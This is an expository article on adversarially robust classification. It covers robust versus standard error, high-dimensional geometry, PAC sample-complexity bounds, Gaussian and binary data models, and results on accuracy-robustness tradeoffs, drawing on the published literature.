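# Robust classification over input neighbourhoods and its sample complexity

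## What it means to classify a whole neighbourhood correctly

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels. Test examples, which are kept out of training, show how often the classifier is wrong on new inputs. Robust classification requires the classifier to give the correct label both at the input and at every point in a neighbourhood around it, such as every image that differs from the photograph by a barely visible change in each pixel.

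Interest in this standard comes mostly from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that a classifier that handled the original correctly now gets it wrong. They occur in image classification, voice recognition, question answering and other fields. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that for one simple kind of data, a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can be too small for robustness, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case over all kinds of data, robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Both results are correct because they answer different questions, which the definitions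 below distinguish.

### Standard error and robust error

Training and test examples come independently from the same unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example:

err(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

For robustness, let U(x) be the neighbourhood of x, also called the perturbation set: all the altered versions of x on which the classifier must still be right, x itself included. The robust error is the probability that a fresh example has at least one mislabelled point in its neighbourhood:

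rob(f) = Pr[ f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

U(x) is usually a ball of radius r around x. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ball contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most r. In the ℓ2 norm, it contains every input within Euclidean distance r of x. The training examples are clean, and inputs are altered only at test time. Every input in U(x) is assigned the label y of the original x, although some other definitions let the true label change inside the neighbourhood. If U(x) contains only x, the robust error equals the standard error.

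An example can count towards the robust error in two ways. The classifier may be wrong at x, or it may be right at x and wrong at a neighbour. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

rob(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ] + Pr[ f(x) = y, but f(z) ≠ f(x) for some z in U(x) ]

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into natural error, where the classifier mislabels the input x itself, and boundary error, where it labels x correctly but mislabels a neighbour. They call it boundary error because the boundary between labels passes through the neighbourhood of x. If a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 test inputs, and another 300 are correct but have a mislabelled neighbour, its natural error is 5%, its boundary error is 30% and its robust error is 35%.

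The split is useful because most of the second term does not depend on the true label. We say that f is consistent over the neighbourhood U(x) if it gives every point of U(x) the same label. This depends only on f and x, so one can check it without knowing y. Let inc(f) be the probability that f is inconsistent at a fresh input. Wherever f gives two labels inside U(x), at least one of them must be wrong, so rob(f) is at least inc(f). It is also at most err(f) + inc(f). Neither low error nor consistency is enough by itself. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" is perfectly consistent but wrong on every input that is not a cat.

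### Why a low standard error is not enough

The error set is the set of mislabelled points. The standard error is the probability that an input falls in this set. If the true label does not change nearby, the robust error is the probability that an input falls within distance r of it. A set can have a tiny probability and still lie close to nearly every point. In two or three dimensions, such a set has to be contrived, for example from scattered specks or a very thin sheet, but in thousands of dimensions even a very simple shape can have this property.

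Suppose the inputs of one class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) in d = 3072 dimensions, with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. Suppose the classifier is wrong on this class exactly in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and that this region holds 1% of the probability. The inputs form a bell curve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. The boundary is therefore 0.23 from the centre of the class, while a typical input is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the centre. These figures come from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which uses them for random noise around a single image of 3072 pixel values.

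The robust error on this class at radius r is the probability that the perpendicular coordinate exceeds 0.23 − r, which any table of the normal distribution supplies:

| Radius r (ℓ2) | r as a share of the typical length 5.54 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 9% |
| 0.23 | 4.2% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 5.4% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 7.2% | 95% |

A change of about 4% of an input's length can cause errors on half the class. This is because a Gaussian vector in 3072 dimensions has almost all of its length parallel to the boundary, where movement doesn't affect the classification, and only about 0.1 perpendicular to it. In three dimensions the same boundary would still pass 0.23 from the centre, but a typical input would lie only 0.17 from the centre, so a change of 0.23 would be large by comparison. If the boundary tilts equally against all 3072 coordinates, the change per coordinate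 is only 0.23/√3072, or about 0.004, compared with a natural spread of 0.1.

Cutting the standard error from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the boundary, from 0.23 to 0.48. No other shape of error set would do better than the half-space. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply here, at least half of the inputs lie within 0.23 of any error set that holds 1% of this distribution.

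Real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but the half-space prediction can still be tested by adding Gaussian noise to them. Ford and colleagues did this with several image networks. For each test image, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error that a search could find. Most images fell close to the prediction. A network trained for robustness departed from it the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. The geometry therefore explains a good deal about these networks, but its prediction uses their error rate in noise, not their error rate on clean images.

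Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked at what happens when the standard error is too low to measure. Their task was to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network that had seen 50 million training points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A search that never left the inner sphere found mistakes anyway, at a mean distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. (For scale: the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.)

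A simpler network in the same study needed more training examples to learn a correct boundary than to reach high standard accuracy. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one per axis, and it classifies both spheres perfectly exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. After training on only one million, 325 were outside it, yet the network again made no mistakes on 20 million test points. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the errors in the coefficients average out, but the network can misclassify a point that lies close to an axis with a wrong coefficient.

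### When a robust classifier exists at all

If the inputs 0, 1 and 2 on a line are labelled minus and 5, 6 and 7 are labelled plus, a threshold anywhere between 2 and 5 classifies all six correctly. At radius r = 1, the minus neighbourhoods reach up to 3 and the plus neighbourhoods down to 4, so a robust threshold must lie between 3 and 4. At r = 2, the neighbourhood of the input 2 runs from 0 to 4 and that of the input 5 from 3 to 7. Both contain 3.5, so any label a classifier gives to 3.5 is wrong for one of them, however many training examples it has learned from.

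What decides the matter is the separation of the data, the distance between the nearest inputs of different classes. Here it is 3, and robust classification is possible for any r below 1.5, half the separation. The same holds in any number of dimensions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that when the classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius r, and finds common image data sets separated by far more than the radii in use. The proof for two classes takes the function

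g(x) = (distance from x to the minus class − distance from x to the plus class) / 2r

and answers plus wherever g is positive. Each distance changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so g changes at a rate of at most 1/r. (The greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves is its Lipschitz constant.) At a plus input the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so g is at least 1, and no move shorter than r can bring it down to zero.

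When the separation is too small, improving robustness can require giving up accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and labels that alternate on stretches of length r. The classifier that labels every input correctly has a standard error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because an allowed perturbation can move any input into a stretch with the other label. A classifier that always answers "plus" has standard and robust errors of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

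The function g shows that a robust classifier exists, but computing g requires knowing the full extent of each class, and a learner has only a sample. Suppose the minus class is uniformly distributed from 0 to 2 and the plus class from 5 to 7, and the learner puts its threshold halfway between the highest minus and the lowest plus it has seen. One example of each class is enough for zero standard error, since the threshold then always falls between 2.5 and 4.5. Zero robust error at r = 1.4 requires a threshold between 3.4 and 3.6, and the learner needs about thirty examples of each class for a 95% chance of that. It needs fewer for a robust error that is small but not zero. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates the same point in two dimensions. If the two classes are only just far enough apart, only one of the many accurate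 lines is robust, and the learner must see examples close to the edges of both classes to find it.

### Counting the examples that learning needs

The thirty examples depend on the distribution and the learner, so a general theory has to quantify over both. The standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, starts with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all thresholds or all networks of a given design. In the realizable setting, where some classifier in the class makes no errors, the sample complexity is the smallest number n of training examples with which some learner can, for every such distribution, reach error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and requires the learner's error to be within ε of that of the best classifier in the class.

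How large n must be depends on the richness of the class, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V, which is the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds that label points plus above some value and minus below it have V = 1, because they can give one point either label but can never label the lower of two points plus and the higher one minus. Intervals that label points plus inside and minus outside have V = 2. Straight lines in the plane have V = 3, and flat boundaries in d dimensions have V = d + 1.

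In the realizable setting the sample complexity of ordinary learning is of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

The proof of the lower bound uses V points that the class can label in every way. The distribution puts probability 1 − 8ε on one of them and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the other V − 1. A learner can only guess the label of a rare point that it has not seen. If it has missed half of the rare points, they have total probability 4ε, and guessing gets about half of them wrong, which gives an error of about 2ε. To see half of the rare points, the learner needs at least (V − 1)/2 draws that land on them, which takes about (V − 1)/(16ε) draws in total.

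The upper bound took decades longer to prove. The obvious learner, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), returns any member of the class with the fewest errors on the training set, but its classical guarantee multiplies V by an extra factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed this factor by training many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and taking their majority vote.

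A majority vote of class members may lie outside the class. The majority vote of three thresholds is also a threshold, but the majority vote of three linear classifiers in the plane can have a bent boundary. A learner that must return a member of the class is called proper, and one that may return something else is called improper. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) notes that proper learners in general cannot reach the optimal realizable bound. Allowing a vote therefore improves the bound by a logarithmic factor in ordinary learning, and it helps much more in robust learning.

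For the agnostic setting the order is

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε²

The square appears because the learner must now compare imperfect classifiers, and telling a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε from one with ½ − ε takes about 1/ε² tosses. With V = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and δ, the realizable case needs 1,000 examples and the agnostic case 100,000. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount an earlier proof that some classes of every VC dimension need order V/ε² examples even when each input has one fixed label, so noisy labels are not the only cause. Plain ERM achieves the agnostic order, so a proper learner suffices here. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, found that ERM uses slightly more examples than necessary only under a finer measure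 that also accounts for how small the error of the best classifier in the class is.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) defines robust sample complexity by replacing err with rob in the ordinary definition. "Realizable" now means that some member of the class has zero robust error. This is a stronger assumption than before because it requires the data to be separated and the class to contain a classifier that uses the separation. Ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, so a bound that holds for every choice of neighbourhood cannot be lower than the two classical bounds. The definition does not determine whether it must be higher, and theorists took seven years from that paper to settle the question.

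### Adversarial training and the costs other than data

The robust counterpart of ERM is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM): choose from the class the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Neural networks can only approximate this, because nobody can search a whole ball of images exhaustively and because an error count has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Adversarial training, the approximation in general use, replaces the count with a smooth loss and looks for weights θ that solve

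minimise over θ: the average over training examples of the maximum, over z in U(x), of loss(θ; z, y)

Each training step first alters the training inputs by projected gradient descent, which starts at an input x, moves a little in the direction that raises the loss most, returns to U(x) if it has left, and repeats this several times. The step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the altered inputs. Zhang and colleagues proposed a variant, TRADES, whose loss has two terms that follow the split of the robust error. One rewards the correct label at x, and the other penalises any difference between the outputs at x and at z, without using y.

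The inner search can miss a bad point, so robust error measured in this way is a lower estimate. Computing a network's robust error exactly is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes. That study considers only networks with Lipschitz constant 1, for which a large enough gap between the top two scores at x guarantees the same label throughout the ball. The computation required is a separate matter from the number of examples, and the theorems on sample complexity assume that the learner has unlimited time. Robustness accounts for only part of the difficulty, since minimising the plain error count (r = 0) is already NP-hard in general, as Zhang and colleagues point out. With robustness, even checking a single input requires a search instead of one evaluation of the network.

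A network may also need more parameters to keep its label constant on balls than to classify their centres correctly. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that an unusual design, a two-layer network whose units compute ℓ∞ distances, can classify n sufficiently separated points with perfect robustness using only n hidden units. In effect, the network stores the points and returns the label of the nearest one. The guarantee covers those n points and their neighbourhoods, but a new input may fall outside all of them.

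## Proofs for specific data distributions: the Gaussian and binary models

The number of examples a learner needs to classify correctly in the neighbourhoods of new inputs depends on the distribution of those inputs. For a few simple distributions, one can calculate this number, and the result can hold for every learner, regardless of its method or computing time.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues did this for two overlapping Gaussian classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

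x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a vector of d numbers that the learner does not know, and the noise is Gaussian and independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ. Plus examples therefore scatter around θ and minus examples around −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ is of order d^(1/4). In a million dimensions, σ could be 20, which makes σ² equal to 0.4√d. A single coordinate then carries almost no information about the label, because the noise is about 20 times larger than the signal, but the million coordinates together determine the label almost perfectly.

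A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, so that all of them point roughly towards θ, and takes the average. Let w be this average scaled to length 1. The classifier answers plus when w·x is positive. For a fresh example the score y(w·x) follows a bell curve with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier errs when the score is negative. If Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, then

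err = Φ̄( w·θ / σ ), with w·θ ≈ √d / √(1 + σ²/n)

In the million-dimensional case, one training example gives w·θ ≈ 50, which is 2.5 standard deviations, so the standard classification error is about 0.6%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that one example gives an error of at most 1% with high probability whenever σ is below a fixed constant times d^(1/4).

Now let an attacker change every coordinate by up to r, the ℓ∞ neighbourhood. The most harmful change moves each coordinate by r against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so that

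rob = Φ̄( (w·θ − r‖w‖₁) / σ )

When the weights spread over all coordinates, as they do here, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d, or 800. At r = 0.5 the attacker lowers the score by 400, when its average is only 50, so the robust error is practically 100%. The attacker can do this by changing each coordinate by only a fortieth of the noise there, because the noise terms raise the score as often as they lower it and mostly cancel in the sum, while the attacker's changes all lower it.

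To withstand the attack, the learner must raise w·θ to about r√d. When the number of examples n is well below σ², w·θ is roughly √d·√n/σ, so the learner needs about r²σ² examples, which is of order r²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice for a robust error of 1%, for r up to ¼. Below r = ¼·d^(−1/4), one example is still enough. In the million-dimensional case with r = 0.5, averaging needs about 100 examples.

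Their main theorem is that no other learner can do much better. With fewer than a constant times r²√d/log d examples, every learner has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always predicts plus and uses no data. For a fixed r, robustness therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Why every learner pays

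The proof starts by drawing each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution, which makes the length of θ close to √d. A learner whose error is high on average over θ must have high error for at least one θ.

The learner then sees n examples. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen them and knows how θ came about should believe that θ follows a Gaussian distribution around

m = n/(n + σ²) × (average of the inputs multiplied by their labels)

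with variance σ²/(n + σ²) in each coordinate. A fresh example adds its own noise to this uncertainty. Given the training data, a fresh plus example therefore follows a Gaussian distribution around m, and a fresh minus example follows one of the same shape around −m.

Suppose that no coordinate of m exceeds r in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract m from every plus example and add m to every minus example. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred at zero, so the altered input carries no information about its label. If a classifier answers plus on a share q of this distribution, it errs on a share 1 − q of the altered plus examples and a share q of the altered minus examples. The average of these two error rates is ½ for every classifier, because q cancels.

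It remains to find the probability that m is small enough. Before the data arrive, the coordinates of m are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance n/(n + σ²), which gives the exact form of the bound:

expected rob ≥ ½ · Pr[ √(n/(n + σ²)) · (largest |vⱼ|) ≤ r ]

where v₁, …, v_d are independent standard normal variables. The largest of d such variables is typically near √(2 log d), and this is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from. For a million it is close to 5. With σ = 20 and r = 0.5, the condition becomes n/(n + 400) ≤ 0.01, or n ≤ 4.

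Four examples are far fewer than the 100 that averaging uses, and part of the difference is slack in the proof, which gives up as soon as a single coordinate of m exceeds r. The attacker can still cancel m in all the other coordinates. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a formula by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal that takes this into account. For two equally likely Gaussian classes with known centres m and −m and noise s, the smallest possible robust error is Φ̄(‖m′‖₂/s), where m′ is what is left of m after the attacker has moved every coordinate towards zero by up to r. Since fresh examples do follow such a distribution once one has the training data, the formula also gives the best robust error that any learner can reach in the model with random θ. For d = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and r = 0.5 the results are:

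| Training examples n | Robust error guaranteed by the bound | Best robust error of any learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 50% | 50% |
| 3 | at least 49.7% | 50% |
| 4 | at least 30% | 50% |
| 5 | at least 0.06% | 50% |
| 10 | nothing | 46% |
| 20 | nothing | 23% |
| 30 | nothing | 5% |
| 37 | nothing | 1% |

The best learner needs 37 examples for a robust error of 1%, while a single example brings the standard error below 1%. This learner improves on averaging because it gives no weight to coordinates in which m is smaller than r, since the attacker can cancel anything those coordinates contribute.

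The proof uses a weak attacker, who computes one fixed shift from the training data without looking at the classifier, then applies it to all plus examples and its opposite to all minus examples. The same perturbation therefore works against every classifier trained on those data. Researchers had already seen something similar with neural networks, where adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. The same lower bound applies if the centres of the two classes drift by up to r per coordinate in the worst direction between training and use, even if no one tampers with individual inputs.

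### A binary model in which the cost disappears

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. The unknown θ is now a pattern of d signs. Each coordinate of x independently agrees with yθ with probability ½ + τ. One example again gives a standard error of at most 1% if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). With d = 10,000, τ = 0.123 is enough, so each coordinate needs to agree with yθ only 62% of the time.

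Linear classifiers need more data to be robust here, much as they do in the Gaussian model. Even if θ is known exactly, the mean score of a linear classifier is at most 2τ‖w‖₁, and the attacker can subtract r‖w‖₁. At any r above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it was trained on. The interesting radii are therefore of order τ, where a linear learner needs at least order √d/log d examples. To learn one sign of θ reliably, the learner has to detect the bias of a coin that lands heads 62% of the time, which takes on the order of 1/τ² ≈ 66 tosses. Ordinary accuracy doesn't require learning each sign reliably, because a weight vector that gets slightly more than half of the 10,000 signs right already gives a reliable score. But the attacker exploits every coordinate that carries weight, including those whose sign the learner has only guessed.

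Thresholding the input before classifying it removes the need for extra training examples to achieve robustness. This step replaces each coordinate by +1 if it is zero or more and by −1 if it is negative. Natural inputs contain only +1 and −1, and a change smaller than 1 cannot carry a coordinate across zero, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The robust error then equals the standard error, and one training example suffices at any r below 1. Even with unlimited data, a linear classifier could withstand only a much smaller radius. In the example, r can be at most about 0.37 if the linear classifier's robust error is to stay below 1/6.

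The two models are equally easy for ordinary learning, so the difference in robust learning must come from where their inputs lie. In the binary model, natural inputs are isolated points, so an altered input can be recognised as such. In the Gaussian model, every altered input could equally well have occurred naturally, so no cleaning step can recover the original. Real data can resemble either case. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, a thresholding layer helped on MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's colour photographs.

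The thresholding result also shows that a lower bound for linear classifiers need not hold for other classifiers. In the binary model, the increase in sample size of order √d/log d applies only to linear classifiers and disappears with a slightly richer class. The Gaussian bound covers all classifiers, and in that model a linear classifier is already the best choice.

### Sharp rates and a robust signal-to-noise ratio

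The Gaussian theorem assumes equal noise in all directions, ℓ∞ perturbations and a particular noise level. Dan and colleagues dropped these restrictions. In their model, the classes are centred at μ and −μ, the noise may have any covariance, and the neighbourhood may be any closed convex set that is symmetric around the input, scaled to radius r.

The robust signal-to-noise ratio R measures the difficulty of a problem by how far apart the centres remain after an attack. Let z be the allowed shift that brings μ closest to zero, with distance measured in standard deviations of the noise. Then R is twice the distance from zero to μ − z. Without an attacker, z is zero and R equals the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio S, which is twice the distance from zero to μ. The lowest possible standard error is Φ̄(S/2), and the lowest possible robust error is Φ̄(R/2).

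Two problems with the same S can have very different R. Dan and colleagues take unit noise and compare a centre whose d coordinates all equal 6/√d with a centre that has 6 in one coordinate and 0 in the rest. Both have S = 12 and a lowest standard error of about one in a billion. If the attacker can change each coordinate by r = 6/√d, he can reduce every coordinate of the first centre to 0, and no classifier then has a robust error below 50%. The same attack only reduces the 6 in the second centre by 6/√d, which makes little difference when d is large. An ℓ∞ attacker can therefore remove a signal that is spread thinly over many coordinates. The signal in the model of Schmidt and colleagues is also spread this way, but r there is small enough to leave most of it in place.

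The main result concerns how fast a learner can approach the lowest robust error. After n examples, the best learner's excess over that minimum is about

e^(−R²/8) · d/n

and Dan and colleagues prove this from above and below, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The rate for ordinary learning has the same form with S in place of R. Because R is never larger than S, robust learning is never faster, and the ratio of the two rates is e^((S² − R²)/8).

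The lower bound uses a version of the one-shift argument that doesn't need a random θ. If an attacker can move the centres from ±μ to ±μ′, any classifier's robust error on the original problem is at least as large as its standard error on the shifted one. A robust problem with ratio R is therefore at least as hard as an ordinary problem with the same ratio, whose rate was already known. For the upper bound, the learner estimates the mean and covariance, uses them to calculate the attacker's best shift, subtracts that shift from the estimated mean and builds the usual linear classifier from the result. Plain averaging doesn't achieve this rate because, with more data, it converges to the best standard classifier, which generally differs from the best robust one. In a 50-dimensional simulation, the excess robust error of plain averaging levelled off above zero.

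For ℓ2 perturbations and unit noise, the ratio between the rates is e^(r‖μ‖ − r²/2), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and r = 1, that is about 13,000. But even when μ is known exactly, the lowest standard error in this problem is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ and the lowest robust error is about 10⁻¹⁹, which differ by a factor of about 15,000. Nearly all of the apparent increase in the number of examples therefore comes from the robust problem's higher minimum error, and both errors are negligible anyway. The rates also describe large samples, since the learner has to invert an estimated covariance matrix, which takes more than d examples. The √d gap of Schmidt and colleagues appears at much smaller sample sizes, when n is far smaller than d, and concerns whether the robust error falls below one half at all.

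### Classes that a robust line can separate

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, object to the Gaussian results in general because the gap depends on the best robust error being higher than the best standard error, whereas many real classes don't overlap. They therefore study data for which some linear classifier has zero robust error, so the minimum error is zero for both robust and standard classification.

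A gap remains between the number of examples needed for ordinary and robust learning. The max-margin learner places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points of either class. Its expected standard error is at most of order ρ²/n, regardless of the dimension, where ρ is the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by the distance that the best boundary keeps from them. For robust learning, however, for every learner and every n, there is a distribution with ρ no larger than a fixed constant (any constant above 20 works) on which the expected robust error is at least of order d/n. To reach error ε, order 1/ε examples therefore suffice for ordinary accuracy, while robustness can require order d/ε. This factor of d is larger than the √d gap in the Gaussian model, and it holds for every ℓp norm with p above 1, including ℓ∞.

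Like the two-dimensional example in the previous section, the hard distributions have only one robust boundary, and as d grows, a learner needs more examples near the class edges to find it. The max-margin learner needs only an accurate boundary, whose position can vary somewhat without losing accuracy. Earlier work had established a worst-case bound of order d/n for linear classifiers, but that bound applied equally to ordinary learning. The new result is that ordinary learning is easy on the same distributions that make robust learning hard.

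The gap closes again if some distance separates the neighbourhoods of the two classes, not just the classes themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a robust version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. For each training example in turn, the algorithm finds the point z in the neighbourhood with the worst score, which can be computed with a simple formula for a linear classifier. If the current weights misclassify z, it adds yz to them, where y is the example's label. The expected robust error is at most of order ρ_r²/n, where ρ_r is the diameter of all the neighbourhoods together divided by their distance from the best boundary. If that ratio is 10, the bound is of order 100/n in any number of dimensions.

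The number of examples can still depend on the dimension through the ratio ρ_r. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r has a Euclidean diameter of 2r√d, so under ℓ∞ perturbations ρ_r may grow with d even when the classes themselves are compact. With that caveat, a small surplus of separation over the radius can affect the number of examples more than the dimension does.

### When more data lowers clean performance

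More training examples bring a good robust learner closer to the best robust classifier, which may not be the best classifier for unaltered inputs. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that for Gaussian classes of unequal frequency, no classifier minimises both standard and robust error. Suppose, in one dimension, that the plus and minus classes have centres 2 and −2 and unit noise, and only 10% of examples are plus. The threshold with the lowest standard error is 0.55, slightly towards the rare class. At r = 1, the attacker in effect moves the centres to 1 and −1. The classes then overlap more, so the best robust threshold favours the common class further, at 1.10.

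Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied how the difference in clean performance between robustly and ordinarily trained classifiers changes with n. They use Gaussian classes and the linear loss −y(w·x), so clean performance is the average score y(w·x) on unaltered inputs rather than the error rate. Every weight must lie between −W and W. Let u be the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Ordinary training gives each coordinate the full weight W with the sign of uⱼ. Robust training also subtracts r|wⱼ| from the score for each coordinate, so it gives a coordinate nonzero weight only if |uⱼ| exceeds r.

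In one dimension, with class mean 1, noise 2, W = 1 and r = 1.5, the expected clean scores are:

| Training examples n | Ordinary training | Robust training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

With little data, u is noisy and often exceeds 1.5 by chance, so the robust learner uses the coordinate and gains some accuracy on clean inputs. With more data, u settles near 1, where an attacker could reverse the coordinate, so the learner stops using it and loses that gain. Chen and colleagues prove that the difference keeps growing with more data when r exceeds the class mean in every coordinate. When r is smaller than every class mean, the difference first grows and then shrinks to zero, but the growth can last arbitrarily long as r approaches the mean. With mean 1, noise 2 and r = 0.9, it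 lasts at least until n = 18.

The formula in their proof mistakenly gives full weight, with the wrong sign, to a coordinate with |uⱼ| below r, when the weight that minimises the robust loss is zero. Correcting this halves the difference at every n, but the curves keep the shape they describe. The figures in the table use the corrected weights.

The error matters more in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), which uses the same formula to study the clean loss of the robust classifier on its own. The paper reports three regimes. More data always lowers the clean loss under a weak attacker and eventually always raises it under a strong one. Under an attacker of intermediate strength, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. With the corrected weights, the intermediate regime disappears from the Gaussian model, because more data lowers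 the clean loss at every n whenever r is below the class mean. The result for strong attackers still holds, as the third column of the table illustrates.

Min and colleagues also give an example that uses the ordinary error count and doesn't rely on the formula. Inputs lie at N positions along a line, with a plus point at height μ and a minus point at height −μ above each position. The classifier is a boundary whose height may change from one position to the next. Where the learner has no data, it leaves the boundary at height 0, which classifies both points correctly. If r exceeds 2μ and the learner sees a plus point, it must lower the boundary to μ − r to classify the point's whole neighbourhood as plus. This height is below −μ, so the minus point at that position is misclassified. Each new position in the training data therefore adds an error. After n examples the expected standard error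 is ½(1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ), which for N = 10 rises from 5% after one example to 33% after ten and almost 50% after fifty. If r is less than 2μ, the standard error is zero at every n.

In this example the two classes are 2μ apart, so at any r above μ no classifier is robust at both points of a position, and the learner gives up clean accuracy for robustness it cannot achieve. The strong attackers of the Gaussian model are similar, since they can reverse the average contribution of every coordinate. Simulations by Min and colleagues suggest that the effect can begin at r somewhat below μ. For one-dimensional Gaussian classes with mean 1 and the ordinary error count, the standard error fell with more data (from three examples on) when r was at most 0.5, but rose before it fell when r was between 0.7 and 1. For a support vector machine in two dimensions with the same class mean, the clean loss already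 increased with n at r = 0.7. These results all concern performance on unaltered inputs, and none shows that more data makes a classifier less robust.

### From the models to real images

A lower bound for a distribution this simple also applies to any richer family of distributions that contains it, because a learner that must handle every distribution in the family must also handle the two Gaussians. No new architecture or training method can reduce the number of samples needed below that bound. This doesn't show that photographs belong to such a family, and Schmidt and colleagues describe two ways in which the bound might not apply to real images.

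The noise in real data may be smaller than in the model. Robustness requires about r²σ² examples, so the number falls quickly as σ decreases. In the million-dimensional example with r = 0.5, reducing σ from 20 to 5 lowers the best possible robust error after one training example from 50% to 4%, and after two examples it is practically zero. Nobody can measure σ from a collection of photographs, because the variation within a class of images isn't independent noise around one central picture.

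The lower bound averages over all directions of θ, so it applies to learners that have no idea where θ lies. Prior knowledge can remove the gap between ordinary and robust learning. Suppose the learner has a list of a million random vectors, one of which is θ. Any two of these vectors are about 1,400 apart, or 70 standard deviations of the noise, so one training example is enough to identify θ, and a learner that knows θ has a robust error of practically zero at r = 0.5. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, already build in some knowledge of this sort, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that building in more could reduce the number of examples that robustness requires. Unlabelled inputs can also supply part of the missing information, since in the Gaussian model they reveal the line on which the two centres lie.

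## Why a robust fit to the training set may not carry over to new data

The proofs for Gaussian and binary data assume a known family of distributions. PAC learning requires a single sample size that is enough for every distribution, so a proof can use only properties of the class of classifiers. In ordinary learning, the standard proof shows that a classifier's error on the training set is close to its error on new data. Robust error, however, can be much lower on the training set than on new data. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite an adversarially trained network that had about 96% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on test images.

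### Uniform convergence

For one fixed classifier, the training error is an average over n independent examples and usually lies within about 1/√n of the true error. But a learner picks its classifier for its low training error, and in a large class some classifiers have a low training error only by chance. Uniform convergence is the stronger property that, with high probability, training error and true error differ by at most ε for every classifier in the class at once. If it holds, the classifier that ERM picks has a true error within 2ε of the best in the class.

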